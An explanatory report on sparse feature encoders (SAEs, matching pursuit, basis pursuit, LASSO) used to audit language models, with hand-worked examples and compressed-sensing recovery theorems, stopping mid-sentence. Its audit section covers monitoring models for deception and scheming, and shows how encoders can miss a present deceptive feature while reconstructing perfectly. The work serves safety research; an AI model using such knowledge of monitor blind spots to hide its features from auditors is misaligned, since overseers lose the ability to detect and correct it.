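# Greedy, convex and thresholding encoders for sparse features, and which of them a safety audit can trust

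## What does a feature encoder do, and what does an audit ask of it?

A feature encoder takes the internal state of a neural network and lists which properties of the input that state represents. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, use feature encoders to inspect language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small open research model, each activation has 512 entries.

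A single entry of an activation seldom has a meaning by itself, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. This assumption is an approximation, and Shi and colleagues also review evidence that models represent some quantities along curves or across several dimensions.

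A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more features than that must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes interference, which means that a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up part of every active feature that overlaps with it.

In symbols, the model is x = Dz, where x is the activation and D is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are the candidate feature directions. Each column is called an atom and has length one. The vector z is the code. It has one coefficient per atom, which measures how strongly that atom is present, and its support is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients. Sparse inference means finding a code with a small support for a given x and D. On real activations the equation holds only approximately, and the difference x − Dz is the residual.

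### Why many codes fit, and how sparsity selects one

When atoms outnumber dimensions, some nonzero codes v satisfy Dv = 0. Adding any multiple of such a v to z changes the code without changing the activation. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that the number of independent directions v is at least the number of atoms minus the number of dimensions. Their dictionary for Pythia-70M has 2,048 atoms in 512 dimensions, so a code can change in at least 1,536 independent directions without affecting the activation.

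For example, three equal-length atoms spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane sum to zero, so if the activation equals the first atom, every code of the form (1 + t, t, t) reproduces it. The code with the smallest sum of squares is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), in which all three atoms are active. The sparsest code is (1, 0, 0), which also has the smallest sum of absolute values. This agreement is why convex methods can minimise the sum of absolute values, called the L1 norm, instead of the number of active atoms, which is much harder to minimise.

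The sparsest code is not always the correct one. Suppose the first two features are both present with strength one. Because the first two atoms add up to minus the third, the sparsest code is (0, 0, −1), which omits both features that are present and includes one that is absent. Requiring nonnegative coefficients fixes this case, but no method can recover the features when all three are equally active, because the activation is then zero. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show that no decoder can distinguish all three features being active from none being active.

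The dictionary D determines which codes can be told apart. Two codes with at most k active atoms each differ in at most 2k entries, so the k-sparse code is unique as long as D sends no nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero. Two quantities describe how far a dictionary is from mapping two different sparse codes to the same vector. Coherence is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms; for the three atoms above it is 0.5. The restricted isometry property (RIP) of order s, with constant δ, requires that (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every code z with at most s active atoms. When δ is small, the dictionary nearly preserves the length of these codes.

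Compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, shows how much a method can gain by using sparsity. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million features, 100 of them active at once. They estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the features, while a single linear map needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096 dimensions, which falls between the two. Both estimates come from formulas with their unknown constants set to one, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. The estimates still suggest that a feature can be recoverable from an activation even when a single linear map fails to recover it.

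### Learning the dictionary and inferring the code

We have treated D as known so far, but nobody knows it for a language model. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) therefore divides the problem into two tasks. Dictionary learning looks for a D that gives sparse codes over a large sample of activations. Sparse inference looks for the code of one activation, given D. Classical sparse coding alternates between the two, solving for the codes with the dictionary fixed and then updating the dictionary with the codes fixed.

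A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does both jobs in one training run, which adjusts an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder computes a code from an activation, and the decoder multiplies the code by a dictionary to rebuild the activation. The coordinates of the code are called latents, and the average number of nonzero latents per activation is the SAE's L0. A latent may or may not match a true feature.

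After training, an analyst can keep the decoder's dictionary, discard the encoder and compute each input's code by optimisation, which O'Neill and colleagues call inference-time optimisation. The learned encoder is faster because it amortises the work, applying one fixed function to every input. The amortisation gap is the accuracy this loses relative to solving for each input separately.

During training, the dictionary and the codes depend on each other. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. The dictionary determines which explanations of an activation are available, and the inferred codes supply the signal that updates the dictionary. Poor inference can therefore produce a poor dictionary, which changing the encoder later will not fix. Someone who searches a model for a feature and finds nothing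 cannot tell from that result alone whether the dictionary lacks the atom or the encoder failed to detect it.

### The three families of inference

Sparse inference methods fall into three families. Thresholding methods compute one score per atom and keep the high scores. In an SAE the scores are u = W(x − b) + c, where W is a learned weight matrix and b and c are learned offsets. W need not equal the transpose of D. Greedy methods build the support one atom at a time. Convex methods choose all the coefficients together by minimizing a single objective.

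| Family | Method | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | ReLU | Keep each positive score, set the rest to zero |
| Thresholding | Gated | One calculation selects the active latents, another sets their size |
| Thresholding | JumpReLU | Keep a score unchanged if it exceeds that latent's learned threshold, otherwise set it to zero |
| Thresholding | TopK | Keep the k largest scores for each activation |
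| Thresholding | BatchTopK | In training, keep the largest scores across a whole batch, k per activation on average; in use, apply one global threshold |
| Greedy | Matching pursuit (MP) | Take the atom with the largest absolute projection of the residual, subtract that projection, repeat |
| Greedy | Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) | Choose atoms as MP does, but refit all chosen coefficients by least squares after each step |
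| Convex | Basis pursuit | Minimise Σ\|zᵢ\| subject to Dz = x |
| Convex | LASSO | Minimise ½‖x − Dz‖² + λΣ\|zᵢ\| |

The BatchTopK rule changes between training and use. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes how developers convert a trained BatchTopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE with a single threshold for all latents. When an analyst runs the converted SAE, the number of active latents can therefore vary widely from one activation to another.

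The encoders' names also don't indicate whether negative coefficients are allowed. The classical greedy and convex methods allow them, whereas the standard SAEs in the table do not. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an axis that runs from "pressure too low" to "pressure too high". Signed sparse coding can cover this axis with one atom, but a non-negative SAE needs two latents. A fair comparison of encoders must first specify whether negative coefficients are allowed, because the three-atom example shows that allowing them can change the answer.

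### An L1-trained SAE takes one step of a longer calculation

The original ReLU SAEs are easily confused with the LASSO because their training loss is the LASSO objective, apart from a factor of one half. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives this loss as ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. But training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on average over many activations. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the encoder processes a new activation with one multiplication and one threshold, without minimising any objective for that activation.

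The link to the LASSO runs through ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. ISTA starts from a code of zeros and repeats two operations: a gradient step that reduces the reconstruction error, then a soft threshold, which moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero. With a step size of one, the update is

z ← soft(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz), λ).

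FISTA is a faster version of the same scheme. At the first step z is zero, so the update reduces to soft(Dᵀx, λ), a soft threshold of the projections of x onto the atoms. If the coefficients must also be non-negative, latent i becomes max(dᵢ·x − λ, 0), where dᵢ is atom i, which is a ReLU with a bias of −λ. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the SAE encoder this way and then replace Dᵀ and the bias with learned weights. Penalizing the number of active latents instead gives JumpReLU, and setting a hard limit on that number gives TopK.

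The single step leaves out the term −DᵀDz, which is zero at the start and matters from the second step on. This term lowers each latent's score in proportion to its overlap with latents that are already active. Once one atom accounts for part of the activation, the evidence for its neighbours falls, an effect Vafaii and colleagues call explaining away.

If two atoms have cosine similarity 0.6, the activation equals the first atom, and λ = 0.1, the first ISTA step gives (0.9, 0.5), so the second latent is on although its feature is absent. Further iterations converge to the LASSO solution, (0.9, 0). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that one step is enough when the atoms are mutually perpendicular, because the L1 problem then splits into a separate problem for each atom, which a soft threshold solves exactly.

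A trained SAE can do better than the literal first step, because it learns W separately from D. In the two-atom example, training could make the second latent's encoder direction perpendicular to the first atom, which would remove the error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) identifies some settings in which separate encoder weights are enough to reach the optimal codes. But with thousands of atoms in a few hundred dimensions, an encoder direction cannot in general be perpendicular to every atom except its own, and O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder cannot recover every sparse code under superposition. One remedy is to stack several steps with learned weights, as in *Learned ISTA*, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents as a deep network that imitates the iterations. A standard SAE has only the first layer of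 such a network.

### Three tasks for an audit

A safety audit examines a model for dangerous properties, such as a disposition to deceive its users. An encoder can miss a feature that is present, or raise a false alarm by reporting one that is absent. How to balance these errors depends on the audit's purpose. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish work on concepts the analyst can name in advance from the discovery of concepts the analyst cannot, and audits can be divided the same way. An audit may also try to show that a concept is absent, which requires stricter proof.

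Watching for a known feature means running the encoder on traffic and raising an alarm when one chosen latent fires. Misuse is rare, so almost all flagged traffic is harmless, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore sets the permitted rate of false alarms by how many cases people can review. It cites a protocol that could send only 2% of cases to reviewers. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains the feature and the monitor flags 2% of the rest. A million transcripts would then produce about 20,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. A single miss may do more harm than a single wasted review, but false alarms are the larger burden in total, and they determine whether anyone can run the monitor.

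The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but this causes more misses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors on AI agents. One had an AUROC of 0.957, meaning a random positive case outscored a random negative one about 96% of the time. But with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught only 64% of the positive cases. An encoder's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for monitoring.

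For this task, a simple alternative to an SAE is also available in the linear probe, a classifier trained on raw activations with labelled examples. Peng and colleagues summarise a comparison over 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE latents did not beat classifiers built on raw activations. Probes need examples of the feature, though perhaps not many. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that, with ten or fewer positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than using a balanced set.

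In an open search, the auditor has no label to train on and looks through the active latents for anything unexpected. An SAE helps because it lists candidates nobody thought to name. Missing a feature is worse here than raising a false alarm, because a person can dismiss a suspicious latent within minutes by reading the texts on which it fires, but nobody has a reason to look for a feature that never appears on the list. However, people can read only so many candidates, and using a shortlist brings back the risk of a miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a safety team that inspects the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that drives deceptive behaviour and concludes that the model is safer. But latents with harmless-looking descriptions, which the shortlist left out, may still drive the deception.

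Showing that a feature is absent is the most demanding use of an encoder in an audit. The most ambitious version is enumerative safety, the hope of decomposing a model into all its features and showing that none is dangerous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that the auditor must be confident that the discovery method missed nothing. A false alarm leads to further investigation and perhaps a delayed release, but a missed dangerous feature makes the audit's conclusion false. The auditor can't see this error in the encoder's output, which is zero whether the feature was missed or is absent.

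That zero is weak evidence of absence even when the dictionary looks right. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against equating an inactive latent with absent information. One reason is absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over its role. Behavioural tests have the same problem. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined an argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to pursue hidden aims, and built a counter-case that the test results could not justify that claim.

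An auditor can defend a claim that specifies what was searched and how. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting that no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. These scores estimate each component's influence on the output. For a sparse code, the equivalent statement would name the layer, the dictionary, the encoder and its threshold, because changing any of them could turn a result of zero into a detection.

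## How can three methods give three answers for one activation?

Many codes can fit one activation, and each method has its own rule for choosing among them. The two examples below are small enough to work by hand. In both, the dictionary is known and correct, there is no noise, and exactly two features are present, so any error comes from the inference method. Coefficients can't be negative, as in a standard SAE. The calculations were done for this report and checked line by line.

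### Example A: two features of similar strength

The dictionary has four atoms in three dimensions:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529), d₄ = (0, 0, −1).

The entry 0.529 is √0.28 rounded, which gives d₃ length one. The activation is x = d₁ + 0.8d₂ = (1, 0.8, 0). The audit's target is d₂, while d₁ is an ordinary feature present in the same text. The features d₃ and d₄ are absent, but d₃ resembles a blend of d₁ and d₂ because it has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each.

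**Thresholding.** The scores are the projections of x onto the four atoms: 1, 0.8, 1.08 and 0. The absent d₃ scores highest because d₁ contributes 0.6 to its score and d₂ contributes 0.48. Keeping the top two scores, the correct number, selects d₃ and d₁ and misses d₂. A threshold of 0.7 keeps d₁ and d₂ but also wrongly includes d₃. No threshold selects only d₁ and d₂, because any threshold low enough to keep d₂ also keeps d₃. A trained SAE might do better because it learns its encoder weights separately.

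*A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) presents the version of orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) for non-negative coefficients, which considers only positive projections and keeps refitted coefficients from falling below zero.

| Step | Projections onto d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄ | Atom added | Code after refitting | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.8, 1.08, 0 | d₃ | 1.08d₃ | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.352, 0.152, 0, 0.571 | d₄ | 1.5d₃ + 0.794d₄ | 0.02 |
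| 3 | 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 | d₁ | 0.2d₁ + 1.333d₃ + 0.706d₄ | 0 |

The first choice is wrong for the same reason as in thresholding, and it causes the second mistake. Atom d₃ has a third coordinate and x has none, so subtracting 1.08d₃ leaves a residual of −0.571 along the third axis. Atom d₄ points in exactly that direction, so the greedy encoder selects it next to cancel the residual there. Together, the two wrong atoms explain about 99% of x's squared length of 1.64.

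The refitted code rebuilds (0.9, 0.9, 0), which is too little along the first axis and too much along the second. The error therefore has a negative projection onto d₂, so OMP adds d₁. The error is then zero, and the procedure stops without adding d₂ to the code. If negative coefficients were allowed, d₁ and d₂ would tie at the third step, and choosing d₂ would give it a coefficient of −0.2, which has the wrong sign for a feature that is present.

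*Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) reports the same kind of mistake in signal processing. Given the sum of two waves of nearly equal frequency, matching pursuit first selected a frequency between them, then made a series of alternating corrections and never recovered the original two. The paper also describes a worse case for OMP, in which the signal is an equal mix of ten atoms and every other atom in the dictionary contains a share of that mix. With 1,024 atoms in total, OMP selects all 1,014 wrong ones before it selects a right one.

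OMP can sometimes recover from a wrong first choice. Plumbley's *Polar Polytopes and Recovery of Sparse Representations* gives a two-dimensional example with atoms of unequal length. OMP picks the wrong atom first and the right one second, and the refit then sets the wrong atom's coefficient to zero. This doesn't happen in Example A, because the error reaches zero before OMP selects d₂.

**Matching pursuit** (MP) leaves out the refit. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses the non-negative version in MP-SAE, a sparse autoencoder with MP as its encoder. On example A, MP adds d₃ at 1.08, d₄ at 0.571, d₁ at 0.352 and finally d₂ at 0.152, which brings the error to zero. So MP selects d₂ only if it runs for four steps, and then at less than a fifth of its true strength.

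OMP misses d₂ because of the refit. Refitting raises the coefficient of d₃ from 1.08 to 1.5, which accounts for the part of the activation that would have led OMP to select d₂. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, writes that refitting significantly improves matching pursuit, so example A is an exception.

**Basis pursuit.** The atoms satisfy d₃ + 0.529d₄ = 0.6d₁ + 0.6d₂, so some of the true pair can be exchanged for the false pair without changing the activation. Every exact non-negative code therefore has the form

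(1 − 0.6t, 0.8 − 0.6t, t, 0.529t), with t between 0 and 4/3.

The coefficients add up to 1.8 + 0.329t. Basis pursuit minimises this total, so it gives t = 0, which is the true code. The final OMP code is at the opposite end, t = 4/3, with a total of 2.24, and the MP code is at t = 1.08. All three codes reproduce the activation perfectly.

With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the LASSO gives about (0.857, 0.657, 0.071, 0). It finds both true features, with slightly reduced coefficients, and adds a small false positive on d₃. If only d₁ and d₂ were active, the penalty would leave each coefficient 0.1 too small, so the residual would be (0.1, 0.1, 0). Its projection onto d₃ is 0.12, which exceeds the penalty of 0.1, so adding a little d₃ lowers the objective.

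ISTA reaches this solution gradually. With a step size of one half, it moves from zero to (0.45, 0.35, 0.49, 0) and then to (0.528, 0.378, 0.495, 0.080). After the first iteration, d₃ has the largest coefficient, as in thresholding. The coefficient of d₄ becomes nonzero in the second iteration. Later iterations shrink the coefficient of d₃ and return that of d₄ to zero. OMP has no step that replaces a bad atom with a good one. Chen and colleagues draw a similar contrast between OMP, which builds a model one atom at a time, and the simplex algorithm for basis pursuit, which starts with a full set of atoms and swaps poor ones for better.

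As the penalty λ rises from zero, the two true coefficients fall by 1.43λ while the false one grows as 0.71λ. At λ = 0.56 the code is (0.2, 0, 0.4, 0), which has lost d₂ but still includes the false d₃. Atom d₁ disappears at λ = 0.88, and d₃ at 1.08. An auditor who raises the penalty to remove the false alarm would therefore lose both true features first. Using a small penalty and then discarding tiny coefficients works better here. At λ = 0.01, for example, d₃ is only 0.007 while d₂ is still 0.786.

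### Example B: a weak feature beside a strong one

In Example B, the third atom becomes d₃ = (0.7, 0.7, 0.141), which is closer to the plane of d₁ and d₂. The audited feature is also weaker, so x = d₁ + 0.3d₂ = (1, 0.3, 0).

The projections are now 1, 0.3, 0.91 and 0. Keeping the top two again gives d₁ and d₃ and misses d₂. The threshold of 0.7 that caught d₂ in example A now misses it too. A threshold below 0.3 would catch it, but with the same false alarm as before.

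OMP now recovers the true code. It first picks d₁, which leaves the residual (0, 0.3, 0). The residual's projection is 0.3 onto d₂ and 0.21 onto d₃, so OMP adds d₂ and reaches zero error. MP gives the same answer because d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular, so refitting the coefficients would change nothing.

Basis pursuit fails to recover the true code here. The exact codes are (1 − 0.7t, 0.3 − 0.7t, t, 0.141t), whose coefficients sum to 1.3 − 0.259t. This total falls as t grows, so basis pursuit shifts weight from the true pair to the other two atoms until the coefficient of d₂ reaches zero. The result is about (0.7, 0, 0.429, 0.061), with a total of 1.19 against 1.3 for the true code. It has three active atoms where the true code has two, so minimising the coefficient sum has produced a less sparse code.

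Replacing the true atoms with false ones raises the total in example A, where 1.529 units replace 1.2, and lowers it in example B, where 1.141 units replace 1.4. Allowing negative coefficients would not change the basis pursuit answer in either example.

The LASSO does no better on example B. With a penalty of 0.1, it gives a code of about (0.653, 0, 0.353, 0), which has two active atoms, one of them false. Changing the penalty can't help, because no positive value makes d₂ active.

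### Strength decides for OMP, the dictionary for basis pursuit

Since the two examples differ in both the dictionary and the strength of d₂, it helps to try all four combinations.

| Third atom | Strength of d₂ | OMP | Basis pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in example A | 0.8 | Misses d₂ | Correct |
| As in example A | 0.3 | Correct | Correct |
| As in example B | 0.3 | Correct | Misses d₂ |
| As in example B | 0.8 | Misses d₂ | Misses d₂ |

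For these dictionaries, the OMP result depends on how close the two features are in strength. When they are similar, the blended atom d₃ scores higher than either feature's own atom, so OMP picks it first. When one feature is much stronger, OMP picks that feature's atom first, and subtracting it reveals the other. The basis pursuit result depends only on whether the exchange raises or lowers the coefficient sum, which the strengths don't affect.

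In the last row, both methods return the same wrong code, about (0.2, 0, 1.143, 0.162), with zero reconstruction error. So an auditor who rechecks a silent feature with a second method and gets the same answer could still be wrong.

The contrast between the methods holds beyond these examples. Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011) explain in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* that whether L1 minimisation succeeds depends on which atoms are active and on their signs, whereas whether a greedy method succeeds also depends on their strengths. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (2014) points out that if basis pursuit fails on one code, it fails on every code with the same active atoms and signs. Plumbley gives an example where basis pursuit succeeds, using a dictionary close to that of example A,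 whose third atom is (1, 1, 1)/√3. Basis pursuit recovers every positive mix of the first two atoms there, although a well-known sufficient condition for recovery does not hold.

OMP can fail even when the atoms in a mixture differ greatly in strength. Soussen and colleagues construct four atoms in three dimensions, two of which are nearly parallel. If OMP selects one of this pair, it has already accounted for almost all of the other, and the small remainder matches a third atom better, so OMP selects that atom next. OMP therefore can't select the pair in its first two steps for any mixture of the two.

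Larger studies also find that neither family is better overall. Schnass (2018), in *Average performance of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP) for sparse approximation*, analysed signals whose coefficients have random signs. OMP did better when the coefficients steadily decreased in magnitude, and basis pursuit did better when their magnitudes were equal. Schnass notes that OMP had a reputation as the weaker method partly because researchers had not analysed its average performance.

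Simulations in *Online Recovery Guarantees and Analytical Results for OMP* (2012) also showed this pattern. One version of OMP beat basis pursuit when the coefficients came from a Gaussian distribution, which mixes large and small values, while coefficients of equal size were the hardest case for OMP. *Sparse Vector Distributions and Recovery from Compressed Sensing* (2011) tested a range of algorithms on seven coefficient distributions and concluded that the choice of algorithm should depend on the expected distribution. An auditor looking for a rare feature seldom knows the distribution in advance. The feature could be about as strong as the others in the same activation, as in example A, or much weaker, as in example B.

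### A perfect reconstruction can contain the wrong features

In example A, reconstruction error is a poor guide to which code an auditor should prefer.

| Method on example A | Atoms reported | Share of squared length unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Top two scores | d₁, d₃ | 47% |
| Threshold of 0.7 | d₁, d₂, d₃ | 71% |
| OMP, two steps | d₃, d₄ | 1.2% |
| OMP, three steps | d₁, d₃, d₄ | 0 |
| MP, four steps | d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄ | 0 |
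| Basis pursuit | d₁, d₂ | 0 |
| LASSO, penalty 0.1 | d₁, d₂, d₃ | 1.3% |

Thresholding at 0.7 has the largest error but still detects the audited feature. After two steps, OMP fits slightly better than the LASSO, even though the LASSO finds both true features and OMP finds neither. The correct code has zero error, but so do two incorrect ones.

For OMP, zero error is especially weak evidence. Tropp notes that the standard version never selects the same atom twice, so its residual must reach zero after at most as many steps as there are dimensions. Three linearly independent atoms can rebuild any three-dimensional vector, whichever features produced it. A small error after only a few steps is more informative, but it can also mislead, as the second OMP step in example A shows.

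Researchers often compare encoders by reconstruction error because nobody knows the true features of a language model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions fixed and computed codes for the same activations with the trained encoder, OMP and two other iterative methods. OMP had the lowest error, 15 to 25% below the trained encoder's. This is good evidence that OMP fits the activations better with the same dictionary, but it doesn't establish that the atoms OMP selected are the features the model was using.

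Synthetic data lets researchers check whether an encoder recovers the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. Three of the SAE types explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of two settings.

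Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found an even wider gap. Across 200 training runs on synthetic data, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full dictionary. The typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest learned atom, although recovery required 0.95, and the codes had about ten times too many active latents. In both experiments the SAEs also had to learn the dictionary, so the encoder may not be the main cause. Examples A and B show that the wrong features can produce a perfect reconstruction even when the dictionary is exactly right.

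## When is each method guaranteed to find the right features?

Examples A and B showed that thresholding, greedy and convex methods can all miss a feature even with the correct dictionary and no noise. Theorems from compressed sensing rule out such misses when the dictionary meets certain conditions. Unless noted otherwise, these theorems assume that D is known, that the activation is an exact combination of at most k atoms, and that coefficients may be negative.

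### Uniqueness comes first

No method can be sure of finding the right k-sparse code if another k-sparse code produces the same activation. Whether this can happen depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Tropp cites the theorem that every k-sparse code is unique exactly when k is less than half the spark. This is the same as the earlier condition that no group of 2k atoms is linearly dependent.

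The dictionaries in examples A and B have a spark of four, so a code is guaranteed to be unique only if it has one active atom. If d₁ and d₂ both had strength one in example A, the code 1.667d₃ + 0.882d₄ would give the same activation, also with two atoms. In a large dictionary of random directions in 768 dimensions, however, any 768 atoms are linearly independent, so the spark is 769 and codes with up to 384 active atoms are unique.

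Uniqueness by itself gives no way to find the code. Tropp notes that finding the sparsest code is NP-hard for unrestricted dictionaries, so no known efficient method works in every case. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that the spark is also usually intractable to compute. Two different codes can also give almost the same activation, and then a little noise is enough for one to be mistaken for the other.

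Coherence, written μ, is easy to compute, and the spark is always at least 1 + 1/μ. To see why, suppose that n atoms combine to zero, and project the sum onto the atom with the largest coefficient, c. That atom contributes c, and the other n − 1 atoms contribute at most (n − 1)μ|c| between them. They can cancel it only if (n − 1)μ is at least 1. Every k-sparse code is therefore unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

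### The coherence bound for OMP and basis pursuit

Tropp proved that OMP and basis pursuit both find the true code when this same inequality holds. So whenever coherence is low enough to guarantee that the code is unique, either method will find it.

The proof for OMP compares the scores of true and absent atoms. Let c be the size of the largest coefficient. Its atom scores at least c − (k − 1)μc, because each of the other active features can lower the score by at most μc. An absent atom scores at most kμc. OMP therefore picks a true atom if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the inequality above. After the refit, the residual is still a combination of the true atoms and is perpendicular to those already chosen, so the same argument applies to the next step, and OMP has the full support after k steps. Tropp credits Gribonval and Nielsen with observing that such proofs also work for MP,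 but without the refit, MP may pick the same correct atom several times.

Coherence alone cannot give a better bound. The three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart have a coherence of 0.5, so the bound covers only one active atom. With two active atoms, the sparsest code contains the wrong atom.

Coherence depends only on the most similar pair of atoms, so a bound based on it can understate how many active atoms can be recovered. In an example from Tropp, neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.2, the next ones 0.04, and so on. The coherence bound guarantees recovery of only two active atoms. But any atom's cosine similarities with all the others add up to less than 0.5, which is enough for OMP and basis pursuit to recover any finite number of active atoms.

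*Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* derives weaker conditions for OMP to recover codes whose coefficients decay in size, which fits OMP's success on the unequal features of example B.

### The exact recovery condition

Tropp's exact recovery condition is more precise, because it applies to one particular set of active atoms. For each absent atom, find the combination of the true atoms that comes closest to it, with coefficients a₁, …, aₖ. The condition requires

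|a₁| + … + |aₖ| < 1

for every absent atom. In other words, no absent atom may resemble a blend of the true ones too closely.

The condition guarantees that OMP picks a true atom at each step. The residual is always a combination of true atoms, so an absent atom's score is a₁s₁ + … + aₖsₖ, where the s values are the true atoms' scores and the a values are the coefficients of the absent atom's projection onto the span of the true atoms. If the absolute values of these coefficients add up to less than one, the absent atom's score must be smaller in magnitude than the largest true score.

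Basis pursuit finds the true code because it has the smallest coefficient sum of any exact code. Any other exact code must use at least one absent atom. Replacing each absent atom with its closest combination of true atoms turns that code into the true one, and each unit of an absent atom becomes less than one unit of true atoms, which lowers the sum.

In example A, the closest combination to d₃ is 0.6d₁ + 0.6d₂, whose coefficients add up to 1.2. In example B the total is 1.4. The condition fails in both, yet basis pursuit succeeded in example A, so the condition is not necessary for basis pursuit, though it is sufficient. For OMP it is close to necessary. Tropp showed that if the condition fails and k-sparse codes are unique, some mixture of the same true atoms makes OMP choose a wrong atom at the first step. OMP may still succeed on other mixtures of those atoms.

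Standard SAEs produce non-negative codes. The guarantee for basis pursuit still holds with this constraint, because a non-negative code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among all exact codes also has the smallest sum among the non-negative ones. Greedy methods need a separate analysis. Shen and Mousavi (2020) show in *Exact Support and Vector Recovery of Constrained Sparse Vectors* that exact recovery by constrained matching pursuit depends on the constraints as well as the dictionary.

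### Thresholding must also find the weakest feature

One-step thresholding cannot go back for a weak feature it missed, so a single threshold must separate every active feature from every absent one. This requires the weakest active score to exceed the largest inactive one (Vompa, 2026, *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*).

Let the active coefficients range in size from z_min to z_max. In the worst case, interference lowers the weakest active score to z_min − (k − 1)μz_max and raises an absent atom's score to kμz_max. A working threshold is certain to exist if

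(2k − 1)μ < z_min / z_max.

When all active features are equally strong, the right side equals one and the condition matches the coherence bound for OMP. If the weakest active feature is a tenth as strong as the strongest, thresholding needs a coherence ten times lower. OMP avoids this requirement by subtracting the strong features first. This difference matters when an audit is looking for a feature that may be weak.

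### What the restricted isometry property adds

Coherence compares atoms in pairs, while RIP covers whole groups. This allows stronger guarantees for basis pursuit.

A short proof for OMP comes from Mo and Shen (2011), in *Remarks on the Restricted Isometry Property in Orthogonal Matching Pursuit algorithm*. If the RIP constant of order k + 1 is δ, at least one true atom has a score of (1 − δ)‖z‖/√k or more. The square root appears because up to k atoms share the activation's squared length. An absent atom scores at most δ‖z‖. OMP therefore chooses correctly if δ < 1/(√k + 1). Mo (2015), in *A Sharp Restricted Isometry Constant Bound of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, improved the condition to

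δ of order k + 1 < 1/√(k + 1).

The permitted distortion shrinks as more features become active. It is 0.5 for three active features, 0.2 for 24 and 0.1 for 99.

Mo and Shen's counterexample shows how OMP can choose a wrong atom. It uses k perpendicular atoms and one extra atom that has a cosine similarity of 1/k with each of them. If all k features are present with strength one, each true atom scores 1. The extra atom's score is the sum of k contributions of 1/k, which is also 1, so OMP may choose it. The restricted isometry constant in this example is 1/√k. Mo gives a counterexample at 1/√(k + 1), and *Improved Bounds on the Restricted Isometry Constant for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Wen, Zhu and Li, 2014) constructs one for every constant from 1/√(k + 1) up to 1, for any k of at least two. The atoms in these later examples have unequal lengths, so for atoms of length one, the exact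 limit for OMP's guarantee lies between 1/√(k + 1) and 1/√k.

The condition for basis pursuit does not tighten in this way. Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, proved that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code if

δ of order 2k < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707,

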